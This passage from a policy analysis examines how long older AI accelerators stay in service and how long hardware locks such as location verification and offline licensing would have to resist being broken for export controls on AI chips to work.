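These ages run from the model's launch, so they overstate how old many individual chips are. Nvidia made A100s until 2024, according to Goedecke, and one from the final year of production would be only about five years old in 2029. The nine-year figure is the time the model stays in use somewhere, which can be much longer than any one owner keeps a chip.

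CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said in August 2026 that pricing for older models was "at or above where it was years ago". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a price index supports at least the direction of his claim. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, which sells price data, reports that the company's index of short-term A100 rents rose 20% between March and September.

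The index doesn't show that rents are back at their highest levels. If H100 rents had also risen 20% from December's $2.10, they would be about $2.50, less than a third of their peak. Intrator may have been comparing long contracts, which customers probably never signed at the peak price. In late 2025 he said that when the first contract for a batch of H100s ended, CoreWeave immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price.

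A shortage probably explains much of the rise, since old equipment seldom gets more expensive when buyers can get enough of the new kind. The share of listed A100s in use went from 74% to 90% while listed capacity grew by 13%, so customers were renting about 37% more A100 capacity in September than in March.

Tom's Hardware also credits limits on power with keeping old chips in use, whereas Kshirsagar expected those limits to drive old chips out. Both effects are possible. Owners gain by replacing A100s if they can get new chips and have a building that can power and cool them, and otherwise they will keep the A100s running.

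The A100 may also be well suited to some current models. Ornn compared the cost of renting different chips to run gpt-oss-120b, which uses only a small part of its network for each word it produces. At full use, a million tokens (words or parts of words) of output cost $0.12 on an A100, $0.15 on Nvidia's newer B200 and $0.27 on an H100. On an older model that uses its whole network every time, the A100 cost slightly more than the H100 and far more than the B200. The A100's advantage depends on its low rent, and it would lose its lead over the B200 if A100 rents rose by about a quarter while B200 rents stayed the same. The comparison between the A100 and H100 also combines tests on different set-ups, and Ornn does not claim to know why A100 rents rose.

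Ornn's prices for longer contracts suggest that the A100 will lose value slowly. A five-year A100 contract costs 80% as much per hour as a one-month contract, compared with 60% for the H100. These prices are estimates by Ornn's analysts, and chips may not be available at them.

The shortage therefore makes 2026 rents a poor guide to what old chips will earn in a normal market. It matters less to whether old chips stay in use, because rents could fall a long way and still cover running costs. Kshirsagar may still be right that chips bought in 2025 will not repay their cost over six years. But the forecast that chips leave service after one to three years already looks wrong, since customers are competing to rent a six-year-old model.

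### A shrinking share of the world's computing power

A chip can lose most of its importance while it is still running, because newer chips add so much more computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Let S be the computing power sold in one year. If sales always grow 2.5-fold a year, they reach S × 2.5ⁿ in the year n years later. Each earlier year sold 1/2.5 as much as the next, so the total sold up to then is

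S × 2.5ⁿ × (1 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5² + …) = S × 2.5ⁿ / 0.6.

The first year's chips therefore make up 0.6 / 2.5ⁿ of the total. This assumes that growth is steady before and after the year of sale and that nobody retires a chip. Retiring older chips would raise the share slightly, and slower growth would raise it much more. Epoch AI sees signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations. The last column of the table shows what would happen if growth fell to 1.5-fold right after the year of sale.

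| Years after the year of sale | Share if growth stays 2.5-fold | Share if growth falls to 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 24% | 32% |
| 2 | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 4% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 5% |

Actual data roughly match the first step. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so chips added that year made up about two thirds of the total by year-end. A generation loses its share more slowly than one year's chips because Nvidia keeps selling it for several years. In Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia chips, older generations fall below half of the total around four years after their introduction. The generation that includes the A100 fell from 87% of the total at the end of 2022 to 21% two years later.

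Old chips' share of total capacity shrinks even faster for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power in general grew 2.6-fold. So chips sold before that year began provided about 38% of all computing power by its end, but only 22% of the capacity for agents.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a group of chips just large enough for one year's biggest training run could supply less than 1% of the computing power needed for the biggest run three years later, if both runs take the same time.

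### More work from the same chips

Chips keep their computing power even as their share of the total falls. Nvidia kept selling the A100's generation, so that generation's combined computing power rose by about a tenth while its share of Nvidia's total dropped from 87% to 21%. A model that somebody could train or run on a set of A100s in 2022 will still run on them in 2026.

Better software lets existing accelerators do more. According to Alpine Macro, software improvements have made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Over about five years, that is a gain of 15% to 25% a year. In November 2026 remarks cited by Rajgopal, Nadella also argued that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

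Improvements in the models matter more, because a small new model can often do a job that used to need a much larger one. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level chosen. Cheaper hardware and lower profit margins contribute to that fall. If they account for a factor of three at the slow end of the range, better models and software would let the same chip do three times as much of a given task each year, or 27 times as much after three years. The factor of three is an assumption, but the gain would still be large if the true factor were considerably higher.

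On those figures, one year's chips would shrink to 4% of the world's computing power in three years, even as better software let them do 27 times as much of the same work as when they were new. Their share would still fall because newer chips can use the same software.

Old chips can't use every improvement. The A100 lacks hardware for the 8-bit floating-point numbers that newer chips use to save time and memory, and the A100s on Delta have less than half the memory of the H100s there. Chip makers also stop updating their software for old chips. In August 2025, Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from new versions of CUDA, the software that most AI programs need to run on its chips. Owners can keep using older versions, but they have to adapt new programs themselves or do without them.

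## How long a lock on an AI chip would have to hold

A lock on an AI chip has to hold for as long as a break would defeat the policy behind it. This period is the governance window, the counterpart of the commercial window for a game or a console. Depending on the policy, it could be as short as 18 months or longer than nine years. Old accelerators stay in use for much longer than some researchers assumed when they suggested that accelerators become obsolete quickly enough to limit the damage from a break. A break could also do a kind of harm that piracy doesn't, because people can keep using a model trained on unlocked chips long after the chips stop working.

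### Two ways to control a chip after its sale

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into an AI chip or its firmware that reports or limits how the owner uses the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several. Of these, location verification and offline licensing matter most for export controls.

Location verification shows roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to servers in known places. A server sends a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has, and the server measures the delay. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area further. A slow reply is less informative, since network congestion can also cause delay.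 O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a restricted country whenever the measurements fail to rule that out.

Offline licensing, unlike a location check, can stop a chip from working. The licence is a signed digital permit for a set amount of computation. A meter on the chip counts the computation done, and when the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner gets a new licence. The chip stores the licence provider's public key, so it can recognise a genuine licence the way a console recognises an approved game. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions a design from the research organisation RAND in which an expired licence would cut a chip to 1% of its performance, compared with the 50% limit that Nvidia imposed on miners.

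The chip has to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, compares this to a deadman's switch, which cuts the power when the driver lets go. A location check on its own only reports where a chip is, but a regulator could make it part of a lock by renewing licences only for chips that pass the check.

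### What US law would require

No US law requires either mechanism yet, but Congress may soon require checks on where exported chips go. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

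Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reports that by July the Act was due to go into the Senate's version with two other chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills. Negotiators had not yet published the final text.

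The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee approved would require less than a lock. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a passage that would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a mechanism on exported chips that can reveal illegal diversion. Periodic audits of the buyer's premises would count, so a company might comply without changing its chips. An earlier draft avoided mandatory kill switches and left stronger measures, such as slowing chips down, to a later feasibility study, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The passage that Rehman quotes sets a deadline for introducing a mechanism but does not specify how long it has to keep working.

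Bill Foster, a Democratic representative and former physicist who co-sponsors the Act, wants to go further. His original plan, which Reuters described in 2025, was to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip.

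In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. The software was designed for owners who want to monitor their own chips, which is easier than tracking chips whose owner wants to hide them.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says that prototypes already work on H100s. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,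 concludes that location verification is affordable and useful for generating leads, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention.

### Would obsolescence limit the damage?

O'Gara and colleagues argue that the short working life of accelerators helps to limit the damage if someone breaks their security. The longer a chip stays in service, the more time attackers have to find a way around its security. If chips last about three years, or owners move to a new generation every two, attackers who find a method soon run out of chips to use it on. And if the maker fixes the known flaws in each new generation, the attackers have to start again. They add that makers could also vary their designs, so that one method would unlock only a fraction of chips.

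The claim that obsolescence can help is modest, and it would be a good one if both premises held. The three-year life is the weaker premise. The paper cites records from Titan and from Meta's Llama 3 training, but neither supports so short a life, for the reasons given earlier. The two-year upgrade cycle is realistic, but it doesn't take old chips out of use, because a company that buys new accelerators usually keeps the old ones running or sells them. Someone who broke the lock after an upgrade would therefore still have chips to unlock.

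If a chip stays in service for U years and the break comes T years after its sale, the share of its service still exposed is

exposed share = 1 − T/U.

If the lock is broken at year two, a chip with a three-year life spends 33% of its service life exposed, and a chip with a nine-year life spends 78%. Nine years is a long life for an individual chip, but even a five-year life would leave 60% exposed.

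Makers sell each generation of chip over several years, which raises the exposure. Suppose a maker sells a chip evenly over four years, roughly as Nvidia did with the A100, and someone breaks the lock two years after launch. The maker has yet to sell half the chips, so 83% of all service years are exposed if each chip lasts three years, and 94% if it lasts nine. If the maker fixes the flaw in every chip it makes after the break, those shares fall to 33% and 44%. In this example, fixing the flaw promptly reduces exposure much more than a short chip life does, but the maker has to know about the break.

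These figures count every year of service equally, which may be wrong for a given policy. A chip's share of the world's computing power falls quickly as it ages, while better software lets it do more of any fixed task. The table applies both trends to a lock broken at year two, using the rates from the previous section. It treats all the chips as starting work on the same day.

| How to weigh a year of service | Exposed, three-year life | Exposed, nine-year life |
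|---|---|---|
| By share of world computing power, falling 2.5-fold a year | 10% | 16% |
| All years equally | 33% | 78% |
| By output of a fixed task, tripling each year | 69% | over 99% |

The first row is the best case for O'Gara and colleagues. If a chip matters only in comparison with the rest of the world's hardware, it loses most of its importance within two years. The last row suits a policy meant to keep one particular capability out of the wrong hands. Almost all the danger then comes late in the chip's life, so a lock that fails at year two achieves very little. Even if the gain were much slower than the assumed tripling, a chip that lasts nine years would have most of its exposure after year two.

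The other premise, that each generation fixes the last one's flaws, has a mixed record. Intel's SGX, which isolates part of a processor so that even the computer's owner can't read what happens there, is a close precedent. Researchers repeatedly found new flaws in it, and Ansari calls its history cautionary. A maker can fix the flaws it knows about, but attackers keep the tools and experience they gained from the last generation. SlySoft, for example, broke later versions of Blu-ray's BD+ faster than the first. A newer version of Nvidia's mining limit lost most of its effect within two weeks of the older one being fully bypassed.

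The Xbox One, however, shows that a new generation of hardware can make attackers start again. Attackers had broken both of its predecessors, but its lock held for 12 years because Microsoft designed the whole console on the assumption that the owner would attack it. That redesign went much further than correcting a list of flaws.

Makers can also fix some flaws in chips already in service. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, proposes a security module that would stop a chip from working unless its firmware was up to date. But the module can force an update only if the break has left the module intact. Similarly, Nintendo could patch the Switch 2's software but not the start-up code in the first Switches.

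### Five candidate windows

How long a lock must hold depends on when breaking it would stop causing harm, which varies by policy. A governance window has at least five plausible end points. The table gives rough lengths for each, measured from the chip's sale.

| The window closes when | Rough length | Policy it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The chip leaves service | Five to nine years, or longer | Making stolen or smuggled chips useless |
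| Its generation is a small share of world computing power | Two to five years | Keeping a lead in total computing power |
| The restricted buyer can get equal chips elsewhere | From 18 months to several years | Slowing a rival country's progress |
| Unrestricted hardware can reach the capability of concern | About two to four years in the example below | Keeping one dangerous capability from spreading |
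| An agreement ends | The term of the agreement | Treaties that limit AI training |

Retirement is the strictest end point, and it suits a lock against theft, since a stolen chip has some value for as long as it runs. Designers have to choose a lifetime even if the policy doesn't name one. In one variant of Petrie's off-switch, each licence permanently uses up one bit of memory, and the paper allows 2,000 bits for daily licences over five years. A chip in service for nine years would need almost 3,300 bits. Five years is a reasonable planning figure for a chip's first owner, but too short for some A100s.

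When world computing power is growing fast, the lock has to hold for the least time if the end point is when the chips become a small share of the world total. At the growth rates used earlier, one year's chips take two to five years to reach that point, depending on what counts as small and whether growth slows. But the world total may be the wrong comparison. A restricted buyer has fewer chips than everyone else, so a batch that is negligible worldwide could be a large part of what that buyer can use. If a policy aims to keep one country behind, the relevant measure is the chips' share of that country's computing power.

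The third window can close suddenly, because governments as well as chip makers decide when it closes. The US government allows case-by-case sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is from the same generation as the H100, released in 2022. According to International Business Times' *US Approved 880,000 AI Chips For China. Pentagon-Linked Firms On List* (2026), the US had approved 880,000 AI chips for China, and companies had applied to export about 3.4 million between December 2025 and May 2026. A lock meant to keep that generation of chips from the approved buyers would have stopped mattering three to four years after the H100's release, even if nobody had broken it.

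Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills attached to the defence bill, would ban sales to China of chips as good as Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The ban doesn't involve a lock, but if its purpose is to delay access by 18 months, a lock with the same purpose would need to hold for about that long. It might need to hold longer, since 18 months is the bill's minimum.

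China could also close the third window by making equally good chips itself. Ansari collects very different assessments of how soon that could happen. In one, Chinese manufacturing is generations behind in key equipment. In another, Chinese chips are approaching recent Western designs, and in a third, independence is "years if not decades away". A regulator using these assessments to choose a window would have to plan for the whole range.

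Smuggling makes this end point even harder to define. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China by routes that included universities and shipments via Southeast Asia. A buyer who can get unlocked chips that way has little reason to try to break the lock on one.

Better algorithms set the fourth window. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) points out that the quantity and quality of hardware needed for a given dangerous capability fall over time. The authors draw the conclusion that export controls have to keep growing in scope. The same trend puts an end date on any lock. Suppose the capability needs K times as much computing power as an unrestricted buyer can assemble, and that the requirement falls by a factor f each year. The window is then

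W = ln K / ln f.

If K is 100, the window lasts about four years when f is 3 and about two when f is 9. These values are illustrative, since nobody can say in advance how much computing power a dangerous capability will need. The formula leaves out growth in the unrestricted buyer's own hardware, which would shorten the window. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that this is already happening, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built competitive models with less computing power than its American rivals.

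The window closes only for the capability that the policy originally named. By the time ordinary hardware can reach that capability, the best hardware may reach a more dangerous one. If a regulator keeps updating the target to cover the newest danger, there is no fixed window. The old locked chips may also matter less for the new target, because it needs more computing power than they can supply.

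An agreement between governments sets the easiest window to test, because the parties can fix its length in advance. A lock may also find it the hardest to outlast, since a treaty can span several generations of chips. Each chip has to stay locked until it is retired or the agreement ends, and every new generation needs a lock that the parties trust. Inspections could make this easier. Ansari argues for the standard that the International Atomic Energy Agency applies to nuclear material, which aims to ensure that cheating leaves evidence. Under that standard, a lock only has to hold until the next inspection, and only against tampering that leaves no evidence.

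All these windows assume that the lock already exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the strongest mechanisms and four more years for them to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. If a policy depends on China lacking equal chips, or on algorithms needing large clusters, those conditions could end before most chips had the lock. Fast growth in sales would reduce the share of unlocked chips more quickly. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, the unlocked chips sold earlier would make up 40% of the world's computing power after one year of locked sales and 16% after two. Those chips would still be available, though, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that their number grows with every year of delay.

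### Why a break can cost more than lost sales

By the commercial standard, a late break costs the maker little because the protected value falls over time, a break removes only part of what is left, and it doesn't reduce what the maker has already earned. The first assumption is true for some of the periods that a lock on an AI chip would have to last, and false for others. The other two seem weaker for AI chips than for games.

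DVD and the Switch did well after attackers broke their locks, largely because most customers never bothered to copy anything. Inconvenience is a much weaker deterrent to an organisation that owns ten thousand accelerators. It can hire engineers to do the work, and if one method unlocks every chip of a generation, it has to find or buy that method only once. A restriction on chips may also fail completely if one chip owner in a thousand trains a model that helps people make biological weapons, whereas a game publisher loses at most a tenth of its sales when one player in ten pirates a game.

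Breaking the lock on an AI chip can also wipe out past gains. A game studio keeps the money from sales made before its disc was cracked, but a regulator who has kept a dangerous model from existing for three years can lose everything if someone trains it in the fourth. The model is a file that its owner can copy to other machines, and later models can learn from its output. Neither the failure of the chips nor a patch that locks them again would undo the training, though the patch would prevent the next model.

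The number of exposed chips can also grow. Suppose a government trusts the lock enough to let buyers in a risky destination purchase 100,000 locked accelerators a year. A break after one year would expose 100,000 chips, and a break after four years would expose 400,000, nearly all still working. Stored-value cards have the same problem, because every card in circulation adds to what the issuer can lose.

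Some of those chips would never have left the country without the lock. Aarne, Fist and Withers recommend promising chip makers access to export markets in return for better security, and O'Gara and colleagues hope that reliable mechanisms could reduce the need for broad export controls. Both suggestions are sensible if the lock holds. If it fails, the government could be worse off than under a simple ban, a risk with no real equivalent in the case of games.

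Secrecy also makes the record of past breaks less useful. Many people who break consoles publish their methods because they want credit. A state that had broken the lock on an AI chip would gain by keeping quiet, because an announcement would prompt a fix and probably stop further shipments. SlySoft kept quiet about its spare Blu-ray key for similar reasons, on a smaller scale. If states are attacking a chip, its lock might therefore be recorded as unbroken for years after it had failed. A regulator would do better to ask how soon it could detect a secret break, which depends on inspections and tests as well as on the chip.

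### What a delay is still worth

A temporary lock can still be useful, because many chip policies aim only to gain time. Chatham House says American controls are meant to slow Chinese AI while the US develops its own, though it expects them to largely fail if nothing supports them. By that standard, a lock that holds for two years gains roughly two years, even if someone breaks it later. The time is more valuable if governments and companies use it, for example to prepare defences against whatever the restricted models could do.

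An evader that has learned how to open one chip still has to obtain, unlock and power thousands of them, and may have to do so in secret. Petrie's stated goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so a handful of opened chips would not count as failure. O'Gara and colleagues put a typical cluster for training the most advanced models at over 100,000 H100s. One smuggling case that CNAS mentions involved 2,400 chips, so an evader would need more than forty deals of that size to reach 100,000. Even 10,000 A100s need about 8 megawatts, including servers and cooling, which is hard to hide from an electricity company.

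The cost of a break matters most when the evader has few chips to spread it over. The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret project with $1 billion to spend. That budget comes to $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips, two and a half times the price of a $40,000 accelerator. For 500,000 chips, it comes to $2,000 per chip, or 5% of the price. Breaking a lock could therefore be well worth it for a country with hundreds of thousands of chips, even if it makes no sense for someone with a small stolen batch.

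The reply is therefore strong against smugglers, who have to collect their chips a few thousand at a time, but weaker when a government exports locked chips openly and in bulk. A buyer who wants to evade the restrictions can then obtain, house and power the chips without difficulty, and only has to defeat the lock.

Even an imperfect location check may help officials catch chip smugglers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that it would give officials an early signal of suspicious activity, raise the risk of being caught and reduce the number of chips that get through. A check that only has to produce leads can remain useful after one smuggler defeats it, as long as some others fail to. Its governance window is therefore less demanding than a lock's. CSET takes a similar view of the value of location checks, and recommends combining signals from the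 chips with physical inspections.

### Who is on the other side

How strong a lock must be depends on how much attackers will spend and whether they mind being caught. Aarne, Fist and Withers use these factors to distinguish three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial one, they spend very large sums and don't mind being caught.

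A cloud company in a friendly country would usually belong in the minimal setting. It could lose contracts, its reputation and its supply of future chips if it were caught cheating, so the lock mainly has to make cheating troublesome and visible. A lock that isn't especially strong could be adequate for nine years, because the threat of punishment lasts as long as the company wants to buy chips.

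Against covert attackers, such as smugglers or Petrie's secret project, evidence of tampering is nearly as useful as resistance to it, provided someone inspects the chips. Aarne, Fist and Withers think that chips which show signs of tampering could be good enough where occasional inspections are possible. The window then depends partly on the inspection schedule. If inspections are yearly, an attacker who needs three months to open a useful number of chips could use them for up to nine months before the next inspection.

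If a government has already decided to openly ignore an export agreement, inspectors learn little new from a broken seal on its chips, so the lock has to hold on its own for the whole window. Aarne, Fist and Withers say that existing technology needs hardening before anyone relies on it in such conditions.

Ansari also sorts attackers into three groups, but by type: companies, well-funded private groups and states. The paper argues that protection needn't be perfect, but that evading it should cost the first two groups more than complying, and should leave evidence when a state does it. Ansari doubts that a state could open thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a weakness introduced during design or manufacture, which every chip in a production run would share.

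Requiring that tampering leave evidence is a good standard for a state that has signed an agreement and wants to keep its benefits. It fits less well with American export controls on China, where the buyer never agreed to the restriction and might not mind being caught. The same country could be in either position depending on the policy, so it makes little sense to call a lock strong enough for "states" without saying what the state stands to lose.

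### When the attackers have AI

The break times in the commercial cases reflect the work of human attackers, except for the Switch 2 jailbreak, which a researcher made with the coding agent Codex. That jailbreak used a software flaw that Nintendo could repair, so it is weak evidence of how long a well-made lock in silicon would last. But a state or company could run many coding agents at once.

Designers can use the same agents to look for flaws before a chip goes into production, which may well make a lock harder to break in its first years. But the agents keep improving after the circuits are fixed. A chip designed with the help of 2026's AI and still in service in 2035 has to withstand attacks that use the AI of 2035. O'Gara and colleagues note that the equipment for attacking hardware is also getting cheaper and better.

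This matters most for long windows. A lock with a 10% chance of breaking in each year of service has an 81% chance of lasting two years and a 39% chance of lasting nine. If the yearly chance starts at 10% but grows by 30% a year as attackers' tools improve, the lock still has a 78% chance of lasting two years, but less than a 1% chance of lasting nine. These rates are invented, and the Xbox One's 12 years suggest that a very good design can start with a yearly risk well below 10%. A lock would need an average yearly risk of about 1.2% to have a 90% chance of lasting nine years, or 6.8% to have the same chance of lasting 18 months.
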